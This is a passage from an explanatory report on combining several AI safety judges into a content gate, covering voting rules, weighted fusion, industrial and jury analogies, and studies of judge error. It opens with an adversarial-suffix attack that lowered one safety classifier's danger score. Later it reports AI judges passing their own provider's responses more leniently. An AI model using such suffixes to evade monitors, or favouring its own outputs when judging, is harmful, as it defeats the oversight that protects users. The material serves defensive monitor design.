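Leong's experiments show how quickly adding safety classifiers can stop helping. Leong attacked one classifier by adding strings of text to prompts, which a search program had tuned to lower the classifier's danger score. This produced 49 prompts that it rated as safe. Three other classifiers then scored the same prompts, and each raised an alarm if the gap between its score and the attacked classifier's was larger than on 95% of clean inputs. The best single classifier caught 46 of the 49 prompts, the best pair caught 48, and adding the third caught no more.

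The thresholds imply a false-alarm rate of about 5% for each detector on similar clean inputs, so by the limits above the panel of three would have a rate of 5% to 15%. Leong did not adjust the thresholds to keep the panel's rate constant, and describes the detection figures as an upper limit on what the panel would achieve at a fixed overall false-alarm rate. An operator would have to hold each of the three detectors to about 1.7% to guarantee a panel rate of no more than 5%, and each would then catch fewer attacks. The third detector missed the only prompt that the other two had left for it to catch, but the test used just 49 prompts from one kind of attack, and the detector may still be useful against other kinds.

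### Giving better judges more weight

Counting flags makes sense if the judges are equally good. If they aren't, a flag from a judge that rarely raises false alarms should count for more. Z. Chair and P. R. Varshney worked out the best weights in 1986 for sensors that each report a yes or a no. Their rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Start with the odds that an answer contains a violation, which are 1 to 99 at a base rate of 1%. Multiply them by r/f for each judge that flags the answer and by (1 − r)/(1 − f) for each judge that passes it. Then flag the answer if the resulting odds are greater than C_FA/C_miss. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a weighted sum:

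Σ log(r/f) over judges that flag + Σ log((1 − r)/(1 − f)) over judges that pass > log((1 − b)/b × C_FA/C_miss).

In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 16 and a pass multiplies them by about 0.21. One flag and two passes multiply them by 16 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.71, so an answer with only one flag looks slightly safer than it did before the judges voted. When the judges are equally good, the weighted rule becomes a simple count of flags. The operator should require three flags to block an answer if a miss is less than about 2 times as bad as a false alarm, two flags if it is between 2 and 140 times as bad, and one flag if it is more than 140 times as bad. Above about 10,600 times, the operator should block every answer, even those that all three judges pass.

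When judges differ in accuracy, the weighted rule can overrule the majority. Suppose judge A has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, while B and C each have a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If A alone flags an answer, the probability of a violation is about 15%. If B and C both flag it and A passes it, the probability is about 4%. An operator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag answers when the probability of a violation is above 10%, which means flagging the first answer and passing the second. Majority rule would pass the first and flag the second.

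The weighted rule remains a standard choice in wireless sensor network design. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside majority voting, the any-flag rule and unanimity. However, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that the operator must know how well each sensor performs, the prior probabilities and how serious each type of error is. If engineers don't know the prior probabilities or how serious the errors are, they can instead set a maximum false-alarm rate and look for the rule with the highest recall within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson test.

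The 1986 rule also assumes that the judges are independent. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it to correlated judges, and the two rules are the same when all the correlations are zero. The extended rule uses the correlations among every pair of judges, every trio and so on, separately for violations and for safe answers. This requires eight figures for three judges and more than 32,000 for fourteen, which is too many to estimate from a few hundred labelled examples. For a large panel, a simple count that the operator has tested on real cases may well do better than an optimal rule with badly estimated weights.

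### Adding a judge or moving a threshold

A second judge doesn't necessarily help. If two judges are equally good and independent, and the operator settles each split by tossing a coin, the pair performs the same as one judge. In the running example, both judges flag 64% of violations and they split on 32%. Adding half of the splits gives a recall of 80%, the same as one judge's, and the false-alarm rate also stays at 5%. Thomopoulos and colleagues prove that no rule based on the two votes alone can achieve higher recall at the same false-alarm rate, though three or more judges can. With two judges, the any-flag rule is stricter than one judge and unanimity is more lenient, but neither improves both recall and the false-alarm rate.

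The limit arises because a vote discards information. A judge that is almost certain casts the same vote as one that is barely persuaded. Thomopoulos and colleagues give an example with four sensors, each with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the sensors send only their votes and any two votes trigger an alarm, the system has a recall of 0.9995 and a false-alarm rate of 0.014. If they send their raw measurements, the system can reach a recall of 0.9998 with a false-alarm rate of 0.001. As a compromise, Thomopoulos and colleagues suggest sending each vote with a few extra bits indicating the sensor's confidence. AI judges can report a score as easily as a verdict, so an operator who collects only flags may be losing accuracy unnecessarily, provided that the scores are informative.

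An operator with one good judge can also reduce misses by lowering that judge's threshold instead of adding another judge. Judge A alone misses 10 of the 100 violations and raises 99 false alarms. Adding judge B under the any-flag rule cuts the misses to 4 but raises the false alarms to about 1,080, because B flags one safe answer in ten and each of those flags counts even if A doesn't flag the answer. If A's scores for violations and for safe answers follow bell curves of equal width, lowering its threshold until it misses only 4 would raise the false alarms to about 310.

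A better second judge can reverse the result. With two independent judges from the running example, the any-flag rule misses 4 violations and raises about 965 false alarms. One of those judges alone would have to raise about 2,290 false alarms to miss only 4. So an additional judge is worth having when it is about as good as the first and makes different mistakes, but the operator should compare it with moving a threshold, which is cheaper.

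Daugman makes a similar point about identity tests in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*. Suppose a strong test wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000 and wrongly rejects one genuine person in 1,000, while a weak test makes each error once in 100. In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine people, the strong test makes 200 errors. Requiring people to pass both tests lets in only one impostor but turns away 1,099 genuine people, a total of 1,100 errors, or 5.5 times as many as the strong test alone. Letting people in if they pass either test gives the same total with the two errors reversed. But Daugman counts both errors equally. If accepting an impostor were more than about ten times as bad as turning away a genuine person, requiring both tests would be better than using the strong test alone, even with these thresholds.

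### Voting in industrial plants

Chemical plants and oil platforms have relied on voting rules for decades. A safety system shuts down part of the plant when its sensors detect a hazard such as excessive pressure. If the system fails to act on a real hazard, engineers call the miss a dangerous failure. If it shuts down a plant that is running normally, they call the false alarm a spurious trip. They name each voting rule by how many of the sensors must vote for a shutdown, so 1-out-of-2 is the any-flag rule for two sensors and 2-out-of-3 is majority rule for three.

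Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) gives figures for otherwise identical devices. The first column of numbers is the average probability that the system fails when a hazard arises, and the second compares its rate of spurious trips with that of a single device.

| Arrangement | Fails when needed | Spurious trips, relative to one device |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 3.3% | 1 |
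| 1-out-of-2 | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

Adding a second device makes dangerous failures much rarer if either device can shut down the plant (1-out-of-2), but it doubles the number of spurious trips. Requiring both devices to agree makes spurious trips much rarer but doubles the number of dangerous failures. The 2-out-of-3 arrangement improves on a single device in both respects, as majority rule does in the running example, but needs more equipment. Kenexis recommends starting with one device and adding others only if it can't meet the plant's targets. It says 1-out-of-2 suits a plant that needs more safety and can tolerate the extra trips, while 2-out-of-3 is popular where a plant needs a high level of safety but can't tolerate them.

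These figures assume that the devices fail separately. Identical sensors may share a design fault, corrode in the same salty air or suffer from the same technician's mistake. Engineers call such events common-cause failures. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on them, and the first guideline on how to model them appeared in an American reactor safety study in 1975. The usual model has a single parameter, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. For 1-out-of-2, the functional-safety firm exida adds a term for shared failures to the one for separate failures:

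probability of failure when needed = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2,

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures for one device and T is the time between tests. The first term is small because it requires two separate failures. The second is β times the failure probability of a single device, and adding more devices does nothing to reduce it.

Most estimates of β used to come from expert judgement or from nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and found values of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment, where a standard handbook gave 5% to 7%. For the transmitters that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, the handbook value was 6% and the field value was 15%. By the formula, with Kenexis' failure rate, the 1-out-of-2 arrangement fails 0.33%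 of the time at the handbook value and 0.60% at the field value, compared with 0.14% if there were no shared failures. At the field value, two devices are still more than five times as safe as one, but they would be 23 times as safe if there were no shared failures.

The advantage of 1-out-of-2 over 2-out-of-3 also shrinks. Without shared failures, the majority arrangement is three times as likely to fail when needed, but at a beta factor of 15% it is only about a third more likely to. Similarly, the any-flag rule loses most of its lead over majority rule when a chatbot's judges share a blind spot. Exida also points out that a higher beta factor makes dangerous failures less frequent in the 2-out-of-2 arrangement, just as unanimity improves in the blind-spot example.

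The comparison has limits. A jammed valve fails every time it is needed until someone repairs it, so regular tests can reveal the fault, but a judge with a blind spot can pass every routine test and still miss the same kind of violation each time. There is also no reason to expect a beta factor of 15% for AI judges. But the search for common causes applies quite well to them. Hauge and colleagues provide checklists that cover shared designs, environments and maintenance, and an operator could make a similar one for shared base models, prompts and training labels.

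### Judges who know the rule

The calculations so far assume that a judge votes the same way under every rule, but people may not. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) study this problem for juries. They assume that each juror has a private impression of the evidence, wants the right verdict and knows that a conviction requires every vote. A juror's vote then affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case the others presumably saw signs of guilt, so a juror who leans towards innocence may decide they are probably right and vote to convict. When enough jurors think like this, unanimity loses much of the protection it was supposed to give. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that it can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that the probability of convicting an innocent person may even rise with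 the size of the jury.

The same reasoning applies to a gate with human reviewers. Suppose three reviewers with the error rates of the running example all think a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so they want to block any answer with more than about a 5% chance of containing a violation. Under unanimity, a reviewer's vote affects the outcome only if the other two flag the answer. An answer with two flags and one pass has a 35% chance of containing a violation, so a reviewer inclined to pass it should flag it instead. Under the any-flag rule, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other two pass the answer. An answer with one flag and two passes has a 0.7% chance of containing a violation, so a reviewer inclined to flag it should pass it instead. Strategic reviewers would make unanimity stricter and the any-flag rule more lenient than they appear in the table of results. These percentages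 hold only while the other two reviewers vote honestly, and once everyone adjusts, each vote carries less information.

People do behave like this to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three or six people acting as juries. Under unanimity, a large fraction of them voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' verdicts fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* objects that the theory leaves out the mistrials and juror discussion found in real trials. A juror who can argue with the others before voting, or whose lone dissent leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, has less reason to vote against their own impression.

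An AI judge that receives only the answer and a list of violations has no voting rule to respond to. But its votes could shift in the same way if its prompt says that a single flag will block the answer, or if developers train it on the whole panel's decisions. A cautious operator would measure each judge's error rates with the instructions it will use in practice, and measure them again after changing the voting rule. With human reviewers, it is probably safer to ask each one for a probability and let the gate apply the rule, since the reviewer then has no vote to adjust.

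## How do AI judges err, and does a stricter rule correct them?

In tests, real AI judges have often had lower recall than the 80% in the running example, and they tend to miss the same violations. A stricter voting rule can make up for lenient judges only if at least one of them flags what the others miss. Few researchers have tested this directly on safety judgements.

### Four judges and two clinicians

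The closest test comes from medicine. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (July 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, so that a chatbot would often lack information it needed. A good reply would point out the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. A confident answer that ignored the gap counted as a violation. Four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) each replied to all 50 messages, producing 200 responses. The same four models then judged every response.

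Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician flagged 24 and the other flagged 15. GPT-5.5 flagged 8, Claude 10, Gemini 14 and Grok 17. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by margins that chance is unlikely to explain. By that clinician's labels, GPT-5.5 caught only 29% of violations and Grok, the strictest judge, caught 63%, while each judge wrongly flagged one or two of the 26 acceptable responses. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient.

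Judges that miss many violations but rarely raise false alarms are good candidates for a stricter rule. The table shows the errors of three rules, measured first against the stricter clinician's labels and then against the other clinician's.

| The gate blocks a response with | Misses (stricter clinician) | False alarms (stricter clinician) | Misses (other clinician) | False alarms (other clinician) |
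|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three flags, so ties pass | 16 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| At least two flags | 12 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| At least one flag (any-flag rule) | 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Switching from the first rule to the any-flag rule halves the misses and adds only two false alarms when judged by the stricter clinician's labels. Judged by the other clinician's labels, the switch prevents four misses and adds six false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

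Violations were also far more common in this sample than in ordinary traffic. If the error rates stayed the same at a base rate of 1%, the break-even ratio would be about 23 by the stricter clinician's labels and about 64 by the other's. The charity from the earlier example, which puts the ratio at 200, should then prefer the any-flag rule whichever clinician is right, but the government department's ratio of 20 is too low to justify that rule under either set of labels. The break-even figures are very rough, because one more false alarm in the sample would raise the 23 to about 34.

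The any-flag rule still missed 8 of the 24 violations that the stricter clinician flagged. Those 8 were among 31 responses that all four judges approved, of which the other clinician rejected 5. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, only about 2 of the 24 violations would have got past all four. Grok alone missed 9 violations and raised 2 false alarms, so adding the other three judges caught one more violation and raised one more false alarm. An operator might do nearly as well by using the strictest judge alone, although that judge probably looks better here than it is because it was picked as the best of four after the results were known.

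Afrasyab presents the comparison of rules as exploratory, and the advantage of a conservative rule as a hypothesis for a larger study to confirm. The comparison covers eight ways of reaching a verdict on only 50 responses, without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The responses answered only 33 different messages. In 14 of these, the chatbot could still have answered properly after the cut, and 7 were tasks such as rewriting a text, where there is little need for uncertainty.

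The two clinicians gave the same verdict on only 37 of the 50 responses, and a larger study would not remove that disagreement. Afrasyab suggests that neither clinician is necessarily wrong. One may want a chatbot to ask questions before it gives any advice, while the other may accept cautious advice in the meantime. In that case, someone has to choose a standard before anyone can count the missed violations.

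Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to whether they were right, because they agreed most on the kind of case where they were most lenient. Across all 200 responses, they were unanimous 88% of the time when the message lacked necessary information and 65% of the time when it could still be answered. On clinical questions with information missing, the judges passed 29 percentage points more of the labelled responses than the human panel did, compared with 21 points more overall.

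### Leniency towards the same provider

GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own responses, while the other three judges passed an average of 70% of them. When it was the only judge, GPT-5.5 appeared to be the second safest of the four models, with a violation rate of 14%. When its own vote was excluded, its rate was 30% and it came third.

Part of this gap arises because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After allowing for that, Afrasyab estimates that it passed its own responses about 10 percentage points more often than expected. For GPT-5.5 alone, this could still be chance. Across all four models, judges were more lenient towards their own provider's responses (p = 0.04). That is the lowest p-value the test could give, because four judges can be paired with four models in only 24 ways. Each provider contributed a single model, so the study can't show whether a judge favours its provider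 or its own writing style.

The voting rule affects how much harm such leniency does. Under the any-flag rule, a judge that is lenient toward its own provider can't cancel another judge's flag, but if ties pass, its vote can decide whether the response passes. Afrasyab also tried excluding the judge from the same provider as the response and taking a majority vote of the other three. By the stricter clinician's labels, this gave 12 misses and 3 false alarms, which is better than letting ties pass but much worse than the any-flag rule.

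### A minority veto among 14 judges

The 2025 study by Jain and colleagues has more judges and more labelled examples, but its task is feedback on school pupils' computer programs rather than safety. Its 14 judges, which range from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old by late-2026 standards.

Most of the judges individually caught less than a quarter of the bad feedback, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, but it still missed more than two thirds of the bad feedback and had a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. About 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so among 1,000 pieces the four-judge rule would catch about 23 of the 75 bad ones, compared with 14 under majority rule. It would also reject about 42 of the 925 good ones.

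Much of this is because the judges often missed the same bad feedback. If 14 judges each caught 25% of bad feedback independently, a four-vote veto would catch about 48% of it, and a majority about 4%. The real panel caught less than that under the veto and much more under majority rule. Some bad feedback must have been obvious to most of the judges, while much of the rest drew hardly any flags.

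Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own had a higher recall than the veto, at 53.5%, but it wrongly rejected 16.2% of good feedback. At the study's base rate, an operator should prefer it to the four-vote veto if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using human labels for the same task, so the veto might do worse on new material.

### Do AI judges usually lean towards misses?

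The two studies so far suggest that AI judges are generally too lenient, but others have found judges that are too strict. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots with 1,124 questions designed to tempt them into endorsing breaches of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One question was whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. ChatGPT said yes, out of respect for the prisoner's autonomy. The experts who labelled the responses counted this as a violation because consent can't make the practice lawful. Violations in the data usually had a similarly reasonable-sounding justification.

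Small or fast models from the same four families then judged the responses. With a prompt that mentioned human rights principles, they made these errors on the responses that the experts had labelled as clearly acceptable or clearly not:

| Judge | Misses | Share of violations missed | False alarms | Share of safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 112 | 10% | 252 | 11% |
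| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 198 | 18% | 195 | 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 229 | 21% | 153 | 7% |
| Fanar | 318 | 74% | 16 | 1% |

Raad and colleagues conclude that three of the four models, all but ChatGPT, produce more missed violations than false alarms. The difference was clear for Grok and Fanar, a Qatari model. Gemini's misses and false alarms were about even, and with the shortest prompt it made more false alarms (224) than misses (189).

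Comparing the number of misses with the number of false alarms is also a weak test of leniency, because both counts depend on the base rate. About a third of these responses were violations. If only 1% were, and the error rates stayed the same, all four judges would have more false alarms than misses, even Fanar. The error rates are more informative. ChatGPT's miss rate and false-alarm rate are nearly equal, while the other three judges have higher miss rates than false-alarm rates.

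Fanar's figures exclude 1,119 responses for which it returned no verdict because its provider's safety filter blocked the request. The filter blocked 61% of the violations but only 20% of the safe responses, so a blocked response was more likely than an unblocked one to be a violation. Counting each blocked response as a flag would raise Fanar's recall from 26% to 71% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 21%. Counting them as passes would cut its recall to 10%. For this judge, the rule for missing verdicts matters more than most changes to the voting rule would.

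The experts had labelled another 711 responses as only partly in line with human rights. When the judges had to choose whether to flag these, ChatGPT flagged 62%, Gemini 55%, Grok 47% and Fanar 9%. An any-flag panel of the four would therefore block at least 62% of these borderline responses. Whether this is a benefit or a nuisance depends on how the operator defines a violation, and can't be determined from a test on clear cases alone.

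Raad and colleagues also report that judges were slightly less accurate on responses from their own family, typically by one to three points on a score that combines precision and recall. This is consistent with Afrasyab's result but doesn't confirm it, since lower accuracy could come from harshness as well as leniency.

By contrast, the AI judge in *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) made nearly all its errors by flagging safe responses as harmful. *SARSteer* tests a way to make models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests, and uses the judge to decide whether their responses are harmful. Human annotators labelled 500 of these responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and rated 186 harmful and 314 safe. The judge missed 3 of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the safe ones, giving it a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 14%.

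In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then explained why it was dangerous or suggested a lawful alternative. The judge seems to have reacted to the subject rather than to what the response said about it. Adding judges under the any-flag rule could have caught at most three more violations, and all 43 false alarms would have remained. Lin and colleagues would have gained more from requiring a second judge to agree with each flag, as long as that judge could recognise a refusal.

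### How category, language, style and context change verdicts

A judge's error rates apply only to the kind of material it was tested on. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found very different levels of agreement for two kinds of content. The researchers, from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, gave six judges 56 answers to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, and 300 answers that offered advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They repeated the test in six languages and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

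The judges' agreement on whether an answer was safe, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for violence and crime, depending on the language. For regulated advice and decisions, alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01, which is no better than chance. The judges still gave matching verdicts about three quarters of the time, largely because most of them passed most answers. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which flagged most of the answers on the ground that an AI model should not give such advice.

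On a panel like this, the voting rule determines which judges' policy the gate applies. The any-flag rule would block most advice because Haiku flags most of it, while under majority rule Haiku's flag would seldom change the result. The other five judges may not have missed anything, since their standards may allow a chatbot to give financial advice. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment was similar advice, so its operator would do better to decide what advice is acceptable than to leave it to a vote. The study has no human labels, so its results show that the judges disagree but not which of them are wrong.

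The same judge could also give a different verdict when only the wording or language of an answer changed. When the researchers paraphrased answers about regulated advice and decisions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same safety verdict in 78% of comparisons and Haiku in 85%. The other four did so at least 97% of the time, but a judge that passes almost everything will look consistent. In one case, Gemini flagged the Hindi translation of an answer for its lack of warnings but passed the English original, which also had none. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that this judge was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. This is a serious weakness when judging advice, which can mislead people by leaving out a condition.

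Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes, such as in the style of a model's output, could raise a safety judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. In the running example, that would raise a judge's misses from 20 to 44. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked AI judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and reports that changes in the models, attacks and subjects under test often reduced the judges' performance to near chance.

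Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that writing a stricter policy into the judges' instructions, as an operator might do when a gate is too lenient, often has little effect. They asked 13 judges whether users' requests were safe under a standard policy and then under altered ones. One counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. Another allowed all mentions of self-harm and banned all sexual content. On a set of 779 requests and responses in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%. When the researchers left the standard policy out altogether, the judges' accuracy under it was about the same.

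The judges could apply the new rules when the task was not presented as a safety task. When Alloula and colleagues gave them the same definitions but asked them to sort the requests into categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most also did well with an absurd policy that banned only ball sports. This suggests that the judges could interpret the altered policies but relied instead on the idea of safety they had learned in training.

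Judges made more use of facts they didn't already know. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, when many judges' training data ended. Explaining the unfamiliar terms improved the judges' scores by about 10% on average. Similar explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual set, probably because the judges already knew most of the regional terms.

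A stricter voting rule may not enforce the operator's policy. If all the judges learned similar ideas of safety in training, they may all miss something that only that policy forbids.

### How much do AI judges' mistakes overlap?

Asking one model several times improves accuracy very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared one vote with a majority of three or five votes from the same model on which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, the errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would. The task was about quality rather than safety, but a safety panel of identical judges would probably have much the same problem.

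Using different models helps more, but they still share many mistakes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so some pairs were much more independent than others. In about half of the shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there. If all the judges in a safety gate share a false alarm like that, even requiring a unanimous vote to flag won't remove it.

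*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed panels with panels of identical judges on safety judgements. The researchers collected responses from five chatbots to 5,000 prompts, ranging from harmless questions to attacks. Three small judge models then voted on each response by majority rule. The researchers tried all 20 possible trios from a pool of six models and compared them with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for mixed panels are medians across the 20 trios.

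| Chatbot | Recall, mixed trio | Recall, three Llamas | False-alarm rate, mixed trio | False-alarm rate, three Llamas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Mixing the judges didn't improve both error rates for any of the five chatbots. On the two GLM models and phi-4, the typical mixed trio raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer violations. On the two Qwen models it caught more violations and raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues correctly emphasise that the mixed trios had higher precision on the GLM models, but the fall in recall also matters to an operator worried about misses.

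The better choice therefore depends on the chatbot as well as on how bad each error is. Given these medians and the share of each chatbot's responses that were harmful, the mixed trio is preferable for Qwen3.5-9B if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, while the three Llamas are preferable for GLM-4-9B above about the same ratio. An operator who puts the ratio at nine would therefore choose different panels for the two chatbots. This calculation is approximate because the median recall and the median false-alarm rate may come from different trios.

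A mixed panel can still catch harmful responses that identical judges all miss. In one example, a chatbot wrote a story in which girls humiliate a boy, and the reference judge labelled it harmful. A panel of three Llamas unanimously passed it. In a mixed panel of three, Llama passed it again, but the other two judges flagged it, so the majority vote blocked it. The reference judge was a larger AI model, Qwen3-235B, rather than a person. A second AI model agreed with its labels on 99 of 100 responses, but the results so far suggest that two AI models can agree and both be wrong.

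### When does a stricter rule correct a bias?

The value of the any-flag rule depends on how often a lone flag is right. Four responses in Afrasyab's sample had one flag. The stricter clinician agreed with all four flags, and the other clinician agreed with two. Chen and colleagues found that the chance of harm rose most sharply between one flag and two. They attribute lone flags mostly to ambiguous responses or to one judge's mistake, and suggest recording or monitoring responses with one flag and sending those with two for a stronger review.

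The two results are compatible. Afrasyab's judges rarely flagged an acceptable response, and the stricter clinician counted almost half of the responses as violations, so a lone flag was likely to be right. In Chen and colleagues' data, only about 1% to 8% of each chatbot's responses were harmful, so the judges had more safe responses to flag by mistake.

A stricter rule corrects leniency best when each judge raises few false alarms and the judges miss different violations. It mostly adds false alarms when the only judge to flag a response is reacting to its subject, as Lin and colleagues' judge did. If that judge instead has a broader idea of what is unsafe, as Haiku did, the rule enforces that judge's policy, which the operator may or may not want. When all the judges pass the same violation, the operator needs a different kind of judge or better instructions rather than a stricter rule.

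## Who should decide when the judges split?

A voting rule settles a split by counting flags. The alternative is arbitration, in which a person or another judge reviews the disputed item and decides. Most of the good evidence on arbitration comes from breast screening programmes, which have used it for decades and measured its effects on hundreds of thousands of women.

Two judges passed the GOV.UK Chat answer about the winter fuel payment, and a third flagged it because its first line could mislead. The operator could block the answer, as the any-flag rule does, which is quick and needs no staff but also blocks many safe answers. The operator could instead hold it for a person, who could move the caveat about other income to the top and send the corrected version, which a vote cannot do. Another AI judge could review it faster and more cheaply than a person. The three judges could also discuss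 the answer, though this might lead the third to withdraw its flag rather than the other two to change their verdicts.

### What a reviewer adds to three judges

In the running example, with three independent judges and 100 violations among 10,000 answers, suppose the gate releases answers with no flags, blocks those with three and refers the rest to a reviewer. Suppose also that the reviewer blocks 90% of the violations referred and releases 95% of the safe answers. On average, the reviewer reads about 1,459 answers, of which 48 are violations and 1,411 are safe. The reviewer wrongly releases 4.8 violations and the gate releases another 0.8 that no judge flagged, for a total of 5.6 misses. The reviewer also blocks 70.5 safe answers and the gate blocks 1.2 that all three judges flagged, for a total of about 72 false blocks.

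Majority rule misses 10.4 violations and blocks the same number of safe answers. Review catches 4.8 more violations than majority rule without adding false alarms, but each extra catch takes about 304 reviews. The government department from the earlier example, which thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, should use review only if it considers each review less than about 7% as bad as a false alarm. For the charity, whose ratio is 200, the limit is about 66%.

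The gain depends on the reviewer being more accurate than the judges. A reviewer with the judges' error rates would carry out 1,459 reviews and produce the same results as majority rule. So would a fourth AI judge of the same quality that settled every split. A reviewer who upheld 75% of true flags and cleared 75% of false ones would do worse than majority rule on both counts, with 12.8 misses and about 354 false blocks.

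The operator can treat splits differently depending on the number of flags, since two flags are much stronger evidence than one. The table compares some ways of using the better reviewer, who upholds 90% of real violations and clears 95% of false alarms.

| Treatment of splits | Misses | False blocks | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, no review | 10.4 | 72 | 0 |
| Refer every split | 5.6 | 72 | 1,459 |
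| Block at two flags, refer lone flags | 1.8 | 139 | 1,350 |
| Refer at two flags, pass lone flags | 14.2 | 5 | 109 |

Blocking at two flags and referring only lone flags to a reviewer prevents 3.8 more misses than referring every split, because the reviewer can no longer release a violation that two judges caught. It adds 67 false blocks, or about 17 for each miss it prevents. Both the charity and the department should therefore prefer it to referring every split. An operator that has few reviewers and worries more about false alarms might choose the policy in the last row. That policy removes nearly all false alarms with 109 reviews, but it misses more violations than majority rule.

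These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judges' and that fatigue doesn't add to them.

### When is an answer worth referring?

If the judges report probabilities, the operator can use those instead of a count of flags to decide which answers to refer. Engineers call withholding a verdict the reject option, and the usual rule for it goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) explain in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that the threshold depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than an escalation.

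The rule adds a third option to the earlier threshold calculation, which compared the expected costs of passing and blocking an answer. Let C_R be the cost of a referral, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If p is again the probability of a violation, referral is cheaper than both when

C_R / C_miss < p < 1 − C_R / C_FA.

If a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the department should refer answers with a probability of being a violation between 0.5% and 90%. That range includes answers with one flag (0.7%) or two (35%). The department should release answers with no flags (0.01%) and block those with three (98%). If a review cost twice as much, the lower limit would rise to 1%, and the department should release answers with one flag without review.

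The range for referral is narrower when the reviewer can make mistakes, because some referrals take time and still end in the wrong verdict. With the reviewer from the running example, and a review counted as a tenth as bad as a false alarm, the department should refer only answers with between about a 0.8% and a 29% chance of being a violation. Lone flags fall just below that range and double flags just above it, so the department would do best with plain majority rule. For the charity, the range is about 0.08% to 4%, so it should refer answers with one flag and block answers with more flags.

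Researchers have tried the reject option on mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a system that uses an AI model's reading alone when the model's confidence is high and sends the other 61.9% of examinations to radiologists. The system found cancer at the same rate as standard double reading and called back about as many women.

### What arbitration achieves in breast screening

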